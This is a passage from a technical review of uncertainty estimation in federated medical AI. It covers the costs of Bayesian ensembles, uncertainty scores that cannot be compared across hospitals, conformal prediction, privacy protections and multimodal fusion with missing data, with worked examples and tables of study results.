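*Explainable, federated deep learning model predicts disease progression risk*, a 2025 study of a type of skin cancer, trained one shared network on tissue images from Cologne, Bonn and Munich. Compared with the earlier model, the AUROC rose by 63% on the Munich patients and fell by at most 2% on the Cologne and Bonn patients. Across all patients, the AUROC was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.95). As in the heart sound data, the benefit varied widely between hospitals, but here a single shared model helped the weakest site without personalization.

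These hospital studies combined random forests or trained single networks, so they do not test whether a federated deep ensemble's uncertainty estimates are reliable in practice. *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, describes uncertainty methods for federated imaging as still under development and identifies differences between sites as the main difficulty.

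## What goes wrong when the two methods are combined across hospitals?

Hospitals could train one ensemble of BNNs together, or each could use whatever method its budget allows, such as an ensemble, dropout or a single network. The main problem with the shared ensemble is the extra computing and communication it needs. If hospitals use different methods, the server has to compare uncertainty scores that mean different things.

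### The cost of an ensemble of BNNs

Suppose the network has 25 million weights, about as many as a ResNet-50. At 4 bytes each, that is 100 MB. Each hospital downloads and uploads the network every round, so 100 rounds transfer 20 GB per hospital. Each ensemble member needs its own run of federated learning, so five members transfer 100 GB, or 200 GB if each weight has a mean and a variance. The table assumes ten passes for every network that makes random predictions.

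| Design | Traffic per hospital | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 20 GB | 1 |
| One network with dropout | 20 GB | 10 |
| One network with SWAG, variances sent once at the end | 20.2 GB | 10 |
| One BNN | 40 GB | 10 |
| Five networks | 100 GB | 5 |
| Five networks with dropout | 100 GB | 50 |
| Five BNNs | 200 GB | 50 |

A hospital's network can probably handle the traffic. At 100 megabits per second, 200 GB takes about four and a half hours, spread over all of training. Computing time is a bigger problem. In one of their tests, Rahman and Nguyen measured 8.6 seconds of local training per round for an ordinary network, 8.7 with dropout and 11.0 for a BNN. At those speeds, five BNNs take 6.4 times as long to train as one ordinary network. Prediction can also take more computing than one would expect from the table. In a benchmark from *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software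 library for these methods, a variational BNN needed about 16 times as many operations per prediction as one network, dropout 10 times and a deep ensemble 4 times.

Fischer, Orescanin and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested whether the benefits of a BNN justify its extra network traffic. They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs with ten clients. The BNN version had random weights in every layer. With pooled data, the ordinary, dropout and Bayesian versions were between 90.1% and 90.9% accurate. The table shows federated results with five local passes per round. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then average loss (negative log-likelihood, lower is better).

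| Method | Same class mix at every client | Uneven class mixes | Two classes per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.7 / 0.37 | 87.3 / 0.46 | 48.5 / 1.56 |
| Dropout | 91.2 / 0.26 | 87.9 / 0.36 | 44.9 / 1.58 |
| BNN, variances averaged | 88.8 / 0.33 | 85.3 / 0.44 | 56.4 / 1.55 |

Dropout was the best method in the first two settings and generated half as much traffic as the BNN. The BNN was the most accurate when each client had only two classes, but every method did badly in that setting. The accuracy of the other two methods also varied by about four points between runs.

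The rule for combining the BNNs also affected their epistemic uncertainty. When the server averaged the variances or used a mixture, discarding the images with the highest epistemic uncertainty did not reliably raise accuracy. Multiplying the distributions worked better. An ensemble of five BNNs with averaged variances would therefore combine each member's poor estimate of epistemic uncertainty with the disagreement between members, which is usually more informative.

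Even without federated learning, Jordahn and colleagues found that local posteriors mostly stopped improving an ensemble's probabilities once it had five or more members. For most groups of hospitals, the benefit probably doesn't justify doubling the traffic. I found no test of a federated ensemble of BNNs on hospital data, so this conclusion combines separate results.

### Scores that mean different things

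Suppose the hospitals use different methods. The hospital with a single network always has a mutual information of exactly zero, because there are no other networks' predictions to compare with its own. A server that interpreted this as low epistemic uncertainty would treat the hospital with the smallest budget as the best informed.

Dropout scores depend on the dropout rate, which someone at the hospital chooses. A connection that is switched off with probability r has a spread, relative to its average contribution, of

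√( r / (1 − r) )

Under dropout, the standard deviation of a connection's weight is 33% of its mean at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 65% at a rate of 0.3. If two hospitals had the same weights but used these two rates, the one using 0.3 would report nearly four times the variance for that connection. *UQ-ARMED* (2022), a study of data that fall into distinct groups, found that SWAG's results also depended heavily on the learning rate, while ensembles were the least sensitive to their settings.

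Total entropy can be computed for any network, but it has the same problem. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity*, point out that shallow and deep networks produce softmax outputs on different scales, so their raw scores are not comparable. Suppose two networks rank every film in the same order, but the second network's scores are twice as large. On a film where the first network's two scores differ by 1, the second's differ by 2. The first then has a confidence of 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58 nats, and the second has a confidence of 0.88 and an entropy of 0.37 nats. If both are right on 73% of such films, the first is calibrated and the second looks more certain only because it is overconfident.

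### Giving confident hospitals more weight

Several federated methods give more weight to clients with lower uncertainty. The server in *FedEU* (2026), a method for outlining features on satellite images, does this on the grounds that uncertain clients are less reliable. If weights were inversely proportional to entropy, the overconfident network above would get 61% of the total.

Weighting by variance can go further wrong when a hospital understates its variance. Suppose two hospitals estimate the same weight as 1 and 3, each with a true variance of 1. The product rule gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. If the second hospital reports a variance of 0.1 instead, the mean moves to 2.8, close to that hospital's estimate, and the variance falls to 0.09, which is far too small.

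*Who to Trust?* (2025) describes a related problem when the server combines the clients' predictions instead of their model parameters. It measured each client's confidence by how closely an input's scores resembled those the client had seen in training. Sometimes, especially early in training, a few clients received nearly all the weight. The paper suggests that the clients' networks had overfitted, and it smoothed the weights to limit the effect.

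Two medical studies have tested uncertainty-weighted averaging. In both, every site used the same method, so the uncertainty scores were more comparable than they would be if sites used different methods.

**CT scans.** Ukaye, Saeed and Nandakumar (2025), in *FIVA*, outlined abdominal organs using five public CT collections as clients, with a sixth held out for testing. The collections had labels for different organs, so each client kept its own last layer and shared the rest. During local training, each client tracked how much every weight varied from step to step. The server then combined the clients' weights:

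w_new = Σ (n_k / σ_k²) w_k / Σ (n_k / σ_k²)

Here n_k is the number of scans at client k and σ_k² is the variance of the weight at that client. Some versions also use uncertainty at prediction time. A client with no stomach labels learns to call the stomach background, so these versions reduce the influence of the background class where the model is uncertain. The scores below measure overlap with the experts' outlines from 0 to 100.

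| Method | Mean of all six collections | Largest training collection | Held-out collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 54.2 | 90.7 | 37.2 |
| Inverse-variance averaging | 65.5 | 88.0 | 47.4 |
| FedAvg, with dropout uncertainty at prediction | 64.0 | 89.0 | 53.9 |
| Inverse-variance averaging, with its own uncertainty at prediction | 66.4 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Training on pooled data | 67.3 | 72.4 | 46.8 |

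Inverse-variance averaging improved the mean by 11 points, but adding dropout uncertainty to FedAvg at prediction time improved it by 10 without doubling the traffic. Part of the 11-point gain may also come simply from giving the smaller collections more weight, since FedAvg gives the two largest 92% of the weight while the mean counts all six equally. Only the largest collection did worse with inverse-variance averaging. A comparison that weighted every client equally would have shown how much the variances contributed.

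Ukaye and colleagues also found lower calibration error than with FedAvg, though the error was still high. They warn that variance estimates become unreliable when a client has little data. Training also needs about twice the memory. Networks trained and tested on a single collection scored 83.0 on average, so the federated model was well short of clinical use.

**Infant movements.** *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) used video to detect fidgety movements, small movements whose absence at a few months of age strongly predicts cerebral palsy. The data came from 36 typically developing infants, divided among three simulated hospitals. Each hospital used dropout to calculate the average entropy on its validation clips, and the server weighted each hospital by its number of training clips divided by that entropy. A variant also used the validation loss.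 The table gives accuracy in percent. Training on pooled data reached 86.9%.

| How the infants were divided | Separate networks | FedAvg | Weighted by entropy | Weighted by entropy and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for training | 78.2 | 85.3 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Half at hospital 1, in training and testing | 78.6 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of training infants at hospital 1, half of test infants at hospital 3 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 85.5 |

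Weighting by entropy changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.0 points compared with FedAvg, which is too little to mean much with so few infants. The separate networks were the least accurate, but they had the lowest average uncertainty in all three settings. At one hospital, the separate network was 62.5% accurate and the FedAvg network 84.8%, yet the separate network's average uncertainty was slightly lower. A server that treated low uncertainty as a sign of reliability would have favored the worse network. The study warns that a model with low entropy can be overconfident and wrong.

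Validation loss is a safer basis for weighting because it compares predictions with known diagnoses, so confident errors lower a hospital's weight. However, it still depends on how difficult each hospital's patients are to diagnose.

### A common scale from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, mentioned earlier as a method that returns a set of diagnoses, can make different models more comparable. It works with any model:

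1. A hospital sets aside labeled films that it did not use for training.
2. For each film, it calculates a score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It sorts the n scores and takes the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold. Here α is the share of errors it will accept.
4. For a new patient, it returns every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

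With 99 films and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new film comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among the other scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, whichever model is used.

Suppose one hospital has a calibrated network with a threshold of 0.60, and another has an overconfident network with a threshold of 0.97. The first hospital's prediction set includes any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40, and the second's includes any with at least 0.03. The sets have 90% coverage at both hospitals, although the probabilities used to build them are very different.

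Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to hospitals with different data and network designs. In a single round of communication, each hospital sends only its threshold and its number of calibration films. The server averages the thresholds, weighted by the number of films, and returns the average for all the hospitals to use.

The averaging partly undoes the benefit of the local thresholds. With equal numbers of films, the two hospitals above would both get a threshold of 0.785, which is too lenient for the calibrated network and too strict for the overconfident one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are on different scales, and they do not prove a guarantee for a finite number of films.

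Their tests used six simulated sites, three with strong networks and three with weak ones, and aimed for 95% coverage. Coverage averaged 96.8% on skin lesions, 98.2% on blood cells and 95.0% on tissue cells. The prediction sets contained on average 3.5 of 7, 3.1 of 8 and 4.8 of 8 possible diagnoses, respectively. These sets were smaller than those of the other methods that reached the target, but a set with half of all possible diagnoses would rarely help a clinician. The sites had different networks and calibration data, but they all trained on the same data, so the test was easier than a real federation would be.

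A hospital with a few hundred labeled cases should probably keep its own threshold, which has a guarantee for its own patients. Sharing matters most for small hospitals. A hospital with fewer than 19 calibration cases cannot set a 95% threshold, because the required rank is higher than the number of cases.

### How coverage fails

Coverage is an average over all patients. Suppose 10% of patients have a pneumothorax, and the prediction sets include the right answer for every healthy patient but only half of the ill ones. Coverage is then 95%. If the same model moves to a ward where 30% of patients are ill, coverage falls to 85%. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis would prevent this drop if ill patients look the same on both wards. However, this requires enough ill patients for calibration.

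Averaging over hospitals can also hide low coverage at one of them. If one hospital has 100% coverage and another of the same size has 90%, their combined coverage is 95%, which meets a 95% target even though the second hospital misses it.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared how 12 methods, including BNNs, ensembles and conformal prediction, perform when new cases lie outside the training data. It used seven engineering datasets with realistic shifts, such as concrete older than any tested specimen and air sensors moved from autumn into winter. With a 95% coverage target, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of familiar cases on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave an answer, and none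 was reliably better than the others.

The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and gives no answer if too few do. Its coverage stayed near the target on the cases it answered, but under the hardest shifts it gave no answer for 85% of cases on average. On the concrete data, it covered only 67% of the few cases it answered.

These are not clinical data, so the exact figures may not apply to patients, but the guarantee would fail in a hospital for the same reason, since a new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting calibration data by where the model will be used. In a federation, that means checking coverage at a hospital that took no part in training or calibration.

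### Secure aggregation

Model updates can reveal information about patients, so a federation may also use secure aggregation, which lets the server compute the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any single one. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two hospitals' updates are 1 and 4 and their secret number is 57, the server receives 58 and −53, which add up to 5.

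To multiply Gaussian posteriors, the server needs only the sum of the precisions and the sum of each mean times its precision. In the earlier two-hospital example, the hospitals send precisions of 1 and 4, and products of 1 and 12. The sums are 5 and 13, which give the same mean of 2.6 and variance of 0.2 as before. Ukaye and colleagues' averaging rule also needs only sums.

An ensemble of the hospitals' own networks is incompatible with secure aggregation, because the server has to run each network separately. *Future-Proofing Medical Imaging with Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a review, describes such ensembles as widely used. β-Predictive Bayes has the same problem, since its server needs every client's sampled networks. An ensemble of several global networks is compatible with secure aggregation, because each network is an average over hospitals.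 But if only two hospitals train a network in a given round, either can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the sum.

Secure aggregation also makes overconfident hospitals harder to find. If one hospital sends a variance that is far too small, the server sees only a sum that looks too certain. The hospitals could limit the effect by agreeing on a minimum variance, which each applies before masking its numbers.

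### Differential privacy

The sum can still reveal something about individual patients. Differentially private training reduces this risk by limiting how much any one patient can affect an update and then adding Gaussian noise in proportion to that limit. With a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance for exceptions. A budget of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7.

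Members of an ensemble must share one privacy budget, because an attacker could combine what each of them reveals. For a fixed total budget, the standard deviation of the noise must grow with the square root of the number of releases, so five members each need 2.2 times as much noise as a single network. If each member also sends variances calculated from patient data, and those count as separate releases, the factor is 3.2.

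The privacy noise then looks like model uncertainty. Suppose five members trained without privacy disagree about a film's score with a variance of 0.01, and the noise for one private network would add another 0.01. If the five members share one privacy budget, each gets five times that noise variance, 0.05, so they disagree with a variance of 0.06. To a first approximation, averaging their scores reduces the noise variance to 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, the same as for one private network, but their disagreement is six times what it would be without the noise.

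If the noise affects all films about equally, it also obscures the differences between them. Suppose the true disagreement is 0.05 for one film and 0.01 for another, a ratio of five. If noise adds 0.05 to both, the ratio falls to about 1.7, and it becomes harder to choose which films to refer.

Collecting data from more patients would not distinguish the effect of privacy noise from epistemic uncertainty, because both shrink as the dataset grows. The hospitals know how much noise they added at each step, but they cannot simply subtract its effect at the end, because training passes the noise through many nonlinear operations. They could measure the effect by training the same ensemble with and without noise on a public dataset.

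*Exploring Uncertainty in Medical Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of 147 studies, also warns that differential privacy, secure aggregation and encryption may add uncertainty or make the model less useful. Research on federated uncertainty often leaves out these protections. For example, *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (Tang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which covers physical simulations, puts secure aggregation and differential privacy outside its scope. No known study trains an ensemble of BNNs across real hospitals with both secure aggregation and differential privacy, or with hospitals using different uncertainty methods.

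## What happens to uncertainty when patients have several kinds of data and some are missing?

Hospitals in a federation can also differ in the kinds of data they hold. One may have X-rays and laboratory values for every patient, and another only laboratory values. Researchers call each kind of data a modality, and they call models that combine several kinds multimodal. Combining modalities can make a model's predictions far too certain even when no data are missing.

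### Three ways to join the data

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, describes how fusion methods are usually classified, by the stage at which they combine the data. Early fusion feeds pixels, laboratory values and notes together into one network. Intermediate fusion gives each data type its own encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of features, and passes the combined features to shared layers. Late fusion trains a complete network for each data type and combines their predictions.

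| | Where a BNN or ensemble can go | If a data type is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | The single network | Something has to fill the gap in the input |
| Intermediate fusion | The whole network, or only the shared layers | The shared layers can use the remaining features, if they have been trained to |
| Late fusion | Each data type's network | The other networks still work |

In intermediate fusion, making only the shared layers Bayesian takes the least computation, but like last-layer Laplace, it cannot distinguish inputs that an encoder maps to the same features.

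In late fusion, the image network and the laboratory network can disagree even when both are perfectly trained, because they receive different evidence about the patient. Members of a deep ensemble all receive the same input, so more training data would tend to bring their predictions together. Late fusion therefore needs a rule for combining evidence as well as an estimate of each network's uncertainty.

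### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 10% of patients have pneumonia, and that for one patient the image network gives a probability of 0.8 and the laboratory network 0.7. If the two results are independent given the disease, the film reveals nothing about the laboratory values once we know whether the patient is ill. Bayes' rule then gives

p(y | image, labs) ∝ p(y | image) × p(y | labs) / p(y)

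where y is the diagnosis. The division by p(y) is there because both probabilities already include the prevalence. In odds, the prevalence is 1 to 9. The film raises the odds to 4 to 1, a factor of 36, and the laboratory values raise them to 7 to 3, a factor of 21. Together they give 36 × 21 / 9 = 84 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

If the laboratory values only repeat what the film shows, perhaps because both reflect the amount of inflamed lung, the probability of pneumonia stays at 0.8. Of 1,000 patients with these results, 200 would not have pneumonia, but a model that treated the film and laboratory values as independent would predict only 12. The entropy of its prediction would be 0.06 nats instead of 0.50, so a referral rule based on entropy would not refer these patients to a clinician.

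Neither a BNN nor a deep ensemble corrects this. A BNN has a posterior over each network's weights but not over the independence assumption used to combine their outputs. Five retrained pairs of networks would all use the same formula and give answers near 0.99. Intermediate fusion can learn how much the two data types overlap, but only from patients who have both.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, measured the effect of double counting on an artificial problem with three classes. Data type A identified class 1, C helped to identify class 2, and B nearly duplicated A. Adding B twice to a model that averaged the outputs for A and C lowered accuracy on class 1 by 0.4 points but raised confidence by 5.6. On class 2, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 11.2, presumably because the near-copies of A diluted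 C, the only data type that was informative about that class.

Their remedy gives less weight to data types that produce similar evidence for a patient, and it kept the changes within about 1.2 points. But two independent clinical tests that agree also produce similar evidence. One patient's results are not enough to tell whether the tests confirm each other or repeat the same information, so reducing their weight could also discard real confirmation.

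### When one data type hides another's doubt

Shared layers often roughly add up a score from each data type. Suppose a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit gives a score of +6, and five networks disagree about the film, with scores from −2.85 to +1.15. From the film alone, their probabilities of disease would run from 5% to 76%. With the laboratory score added, they run from 96% to 99.9%. The networks still disagree about the film as much as before, but their output probabilities are now nearly the same, so the mutual information is close to zero.

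A hospital could catch this by also recording the prediction from each data type alone. *EnTrust* (2026), a method for outlining structures on several kinds of scan, builds this comparison into the network. It treats conflict between scans as the main source of uncertainty, on the grounds that ordinary fusion averages the conflict away. The paper reports better results than an ensemble of five networks while using about half the memory.

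### Fusion on real patients

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested fusion for detecting 25 conditions in intensive-care patients who each had an X-ray and a record of measurements over time. The last column averages the AUC over referral rates, with the most uncertain patients referred first.

| Input | AUC | Calibration error (%) | AUC averaged over referral rates |
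|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 1.4 | 0.625 |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 9.4 | 0.643 |
| Both, intermediate fusion | 0.739 | 2.1 | 0.705 |

Fusion improved the ranking of patients but made calibration slightly worse than with records alone. Calibration was also worse with two other fusion designs. Referral lowered the average AUC for all three models in the table and for both other fusion designs, although part of the drop may come from the mix of patients who remain, as in the retinal study. Referral did raise the AUC, from 0.742 to 0.764, when the team trained the fused model with extra weight on patients with the rarer conditions, but that version had a calibration error of 4.9%.

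The team blames overconfidence about patients who have a condition, for whom the fused model's calibration error averaged 49%. But that figure probably reflects how rare the conditions are as much as any fault in the model. If one person in ten in a group is ill and a model gives everyone in the group a 10% risk, the model is perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the ill people alone is 90%.

The same three researchers also tested uncertainty methods on a model that combines several kinds of patient data, in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026). They predicted death in hospital for 6,215 patients, 1,242 of them in the test set.

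| Method | AUC | AUC averaged over referral rates |
|---|---|---|
| One plain network | 0.819 | 0.659 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Mean-field BNN, ordinary prior | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| Mean-field BNN, prior from context inputs | 0.835 | 0.857 |

The ensemble did not improve referral in this study. The best method resembles the function-space BNN described earlier, which Rudner also worked on. Its context inputs were deliberately damaged records and films, and patients whose film and record match poorly. Damaged inputs alone gave 0.841 in the last column and poorly matched patients alone gave 0.749, so most of the gain came from the damaged inputs. The averages include referral rates up to 99%, a rate that leaves only about 12 patients unreferred and that no hospital would use. The study also excluded every patient who lacked either data type.

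### Should a missing scan always lower confidence?

Missing data cannot reduce the average entropy of correct predictions, but they can reduce the entropy for a particular patient. Suppose 100 patients all have a 10% risk of illness according to their X-rays. A blood test then picks out ten patients, five of whom are ill, and five of the other 90 are also ill. With the test, the risk is 50% for the ten and 5.6% for the rest. Average entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.262 nats, but confidence for the ten patients falls from 90% to 50%. If their blood test were missing, confidence should return to 90%.

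*Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter rule, that confidence should never rise for any case when a data type is removed. Two kinds of model, tested on five datasets of faces, digits, birds, other animals and Android software, broke this rule in 2.8% to 44.4% of removals. Some of these violations may be legitimate, since a perfect model would break the rule for 10% of patients in the blood-test example, but 44% looks too high. The models also relied too heavily on different data types for different cases, so giving one type less weight everywhere would not have helped.

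Ma and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = max(0, confidence with fewer data types − confidence with more)

The confidence penalty lowered the violation rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 39% to 15% on faces and from 44% to 29% on animals. Accuracy rose slightly, usually by less than it varied between runs. The penalty has a serious drawback for a clinic, because it discourages the model from becoming less sure when a new test contradicts the film. *SimMLM* (2025) instead penalizes the network when adding data types raises its loss, and reports lower calibration error than the confidence penalty in every setting.

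There is little direct evidence on patients. Moayedikia reviewed methods for missing data types, including several for brain tumors and Alzheimer's disease, and found that none of them measured whether confidence stayed calibrated when a type was missing. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), the AUC on one of its two clinical tasks fell from 0.843 when patients had three of the four data types to 0.805 when they had two. A model that kept the same confidence in both cases would be miscalibrated in at least one.

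### Methods that let uncertainty grow

The simplest method blanks out whole data types at random during training, so that the network learns to predict from every combination. If data are also missing at random in use, the network learns the right probability for each combination. But hospitals do not order scans at random. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients get a CT scan and 60 of those 200 are ill, while 40 of the other 800 are ill. A network trained only on the 200, with scans blanked out at random, starts from a 30% risk for patients without a scan, whose true rate is 5%. The training data therefore need to include patients who never had the scan.

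In a product of experts, each data type has an encoder, or expert, that outputs a Gaussian distribution over a shared set of hidden features. The model multiplies these distributions with a prior, using the same arithmetic as for multiplying hospitals' posteriors. If the prior has variance 1, the X-ray expert 0.5 and the laboratory expert 1, the precisions add up to 4, so the combined variance is 0.25. Without the X-ray, the precision falls to 2 and the variance doubles to 0.5, as it should when data are missing. But adding a copy of the laboratory expert lowers the variance from 0.25 to 0.2, because the product assumes the experts are independent. A mixture of experts averages the distributions instead, so copies do not make it narrower.

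*PRA-PoE* (2026), a method for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, keeps the experts for missing data types and gives them features filled in from the patient's available data. These experts learn larger variances and so get less weight, but a filled-in scan contains no new information about the patient, so any precision its expert adds is a mild form of double counting.

*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) found that a product predicted lung damage after radiotherapy better than a mixture did. The model's uncertainty was about the same on patients from an outside group as on the original patients, which the paper treats as a strength. But a model whose uncertainty does not respond to unfamiliar patients would give the same result, so the finding is reassuring only if the model's error rate also stayed the same.

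**Evidential fusion.** *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) introduced the standard version of this approach. For each data type, a network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each of K diagnoses, and the model converts it into beliefs and an uncertainty:

S = Σ e_k + K,  belief_k = e_k / S,  u = K / S

With two diagnoses and evidence of 3 and 0, the belief in the first diagnosis is 0.6 and u is 0.4. A missing data type has no evidence, so its u is 1. Dempster's rule then combines the data types. The combined uncertainty is

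u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

where C is the conflict, the sum of the products of beliefs in different diagnoses. Combining u = 0.4 with a missing type leaves 0.4, as it should. Combining it with an exact copy of itself gives 0.16, which is double counting again.

Combining contradictory data can lower the uncertainty u. If the X-ray gives a belief of 0.8 in pneumonia and the laboratory values give 0.8 in no pneumonia, each has u = 0.2 and the conflict C is 0.64. The combined u is 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11, lower than either source's u, although the probability of pneumonia is 50%. A hospital with such a model should use the entropy of the probabilities to decide which patients to refer, since u only measures how much evidence there is.

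In Wang and colleagues' tests on non-medical data, the 2021 method was also badly underconfident when there were many classes. On photographs of leaves from 100 species, it was 88% accurate but had a calibration error of 82%.

*Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (Xing, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to survival in four cancers, using microscope slides of tumors and measurements of gene activity. Each data type has an evidence strength, which is zero when the type is missing. After training with 60% of the data removed at random, the model put pairs of breast cancer patients with both data types in the right order of survival 71.5% of the time, against 69.8% for the best of the four other models tested, a difference well within the variation between test groups. Its Brier score was almost the same as after training on complete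 data (0.059 against 0.057). The formula guarantees that the model's evidence strength falls when a type is missing, but not that it falls by the right amount.

Moayedikia checks the amount of uncertainty directly with conformal prediction, using a separate threshold for each combination of available data types. On a task of judging sentiment from text, sound and video, coverage was between 88.1% and 90.7% for all seven combinations, against a 90% target. Each combination needs about 100 calibration cases for a stable threshold. With five data types there are 31 combinations, so a hospital would need about 3,100 patients, and rare combinations would still have too few cases.

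The method also reports an uncertainty for each data type, meant to show which missing test is worth doing. But a missing type gets the maximum uncertainty for every patient, so this value cannot show which patients' treatment a scan might change.

### When hospitals hold different data types

A federation might include a city hospital with X-rays and records, a clinic with only X-rays and a clinic with only records, all using intermediate fusion.

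| Part of the network | City hospital | X-ray clinic | Records clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray encoder | Can train it | Can train it | Has nothing to train it on |
| Record encoder | Can train it | Has nothing to train it on | Can train it |
| Shared layers | Sees both kinds of features | Sees X-ray features only | Sees record features only |

The server can average each encoder, but only over the hospitals that trained it. Suppose a weight in the X-ray encoder starts at 0.2, and both hospitals with X-rays move it to 0.8. If the records clinic returns its copy unchanged and all three count equally, the average is 0.6, and a third of the progress is lost in every round. All three can average the shared layers, but each site pulls them toward relying on the data it has. *Learning Reconfigurable Representations for Multimodal Federated Learning with Missing Data* (2025) identifies this uneven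 learning as a key difficulty and adds that individual patients within one hospital can also lack data.

With a BNN, the records clinic's correct posterior over the X-ray encoder is the prior, because none of its data depend on those weights. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the city hospital's films reduce it to 0.09. The exact rule divides out the extra copy of the prior and keeps 0.09. Averaging the two variances gives 0.55, which loses most of the information from the films. In the next round, the variance can instead become too small. If the server sends out the combined posterior, the records clinic returns it unchanged, and the server multiplies the two copies without dividing out the extra one, the variance halves without any new films. Leaving untrained parts of the model out of a hospital's update avoids both errors.

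The records clinic could still use the trained X-ray encoder for a patient who arrives with a film. The uncertainty estimates from its BNN or ensemble would then be based entirely on other hospitals' films, and the clinic would have no films of its own to check their calibration.

Most federated methods try to fill in the missing data. *FediLoRA* (2025) lists earlier methods that replace the missing features with zeros or with typical features for each class, or that reconstruct them. Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoE-FL*, generate the missing features with a network guided by such typical features. Roth and colleagues (2026), in *FedCoRe*, warn that tests on complete data often make federations look better than they are. They first ask whether training together helps patients with missing data, then freeze that model and ask whether filling in the missing data helps further.

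*Probabilistic Feature Imputation and Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Federated Aggregation* (Shahid, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers that attach an uncertainty to the filled-in data. It simulates ten hospitals with chest X-rays, only some of which also had the radiologists' reports. A network predicts 256 report features from the image, with a variance σ² for each, and multiplies each feature by 1 / (1 + σ²), so a feature with a variance of 0.25 keeps 80% of its value and one with a variance of 4 keeps 20%. The server gives more weight to hospitals with lower average variance. The table shows the AUC in percent, averaged over 14 findings.

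| Method | 8 of 10 hospitals lack reports | 4 of 10 lack reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros for the missing features | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Predicted features, no variance | 77.4 | 81.3 |
| Predicted features with variance | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| The same, with hospitals weighted by variance | 82.8 | 85.9 |

The gains are consistent, but the hospitals without reports all had films from one collection, and those with reports all had films from another. Weighting by variance may therefore have partly changed the balance between the collections. Radiologists also write the report after reading the film, so in practice it would arrive with the diagnosis.

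Shahid and colleagues checked calibration only for the predicted report features, where the error was 0.042, and not for the diagnoses. Their variance comes from a single network and represents aleatoric uncertainty, and they leave epistemic uncertainty to future work. They describe uncertainty in multimodal federated learning as underexplored. Federated studies that use uncertainty often have only one data type. For example, *UG-FedDA* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) weights Alzheimer's centers by the variance from Monte Carlo dropout but uses only MRI.

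Filling in missing features cannot solve the double-counting problem if no hospital in the federation has both data types for the same patients. One hospital can learn that a film like this patient's gives a probability of 0.8, and another that laboratory values like these give 0.7, but they cannot determine from their records whether the combined probability is 0.8 or 0.99.
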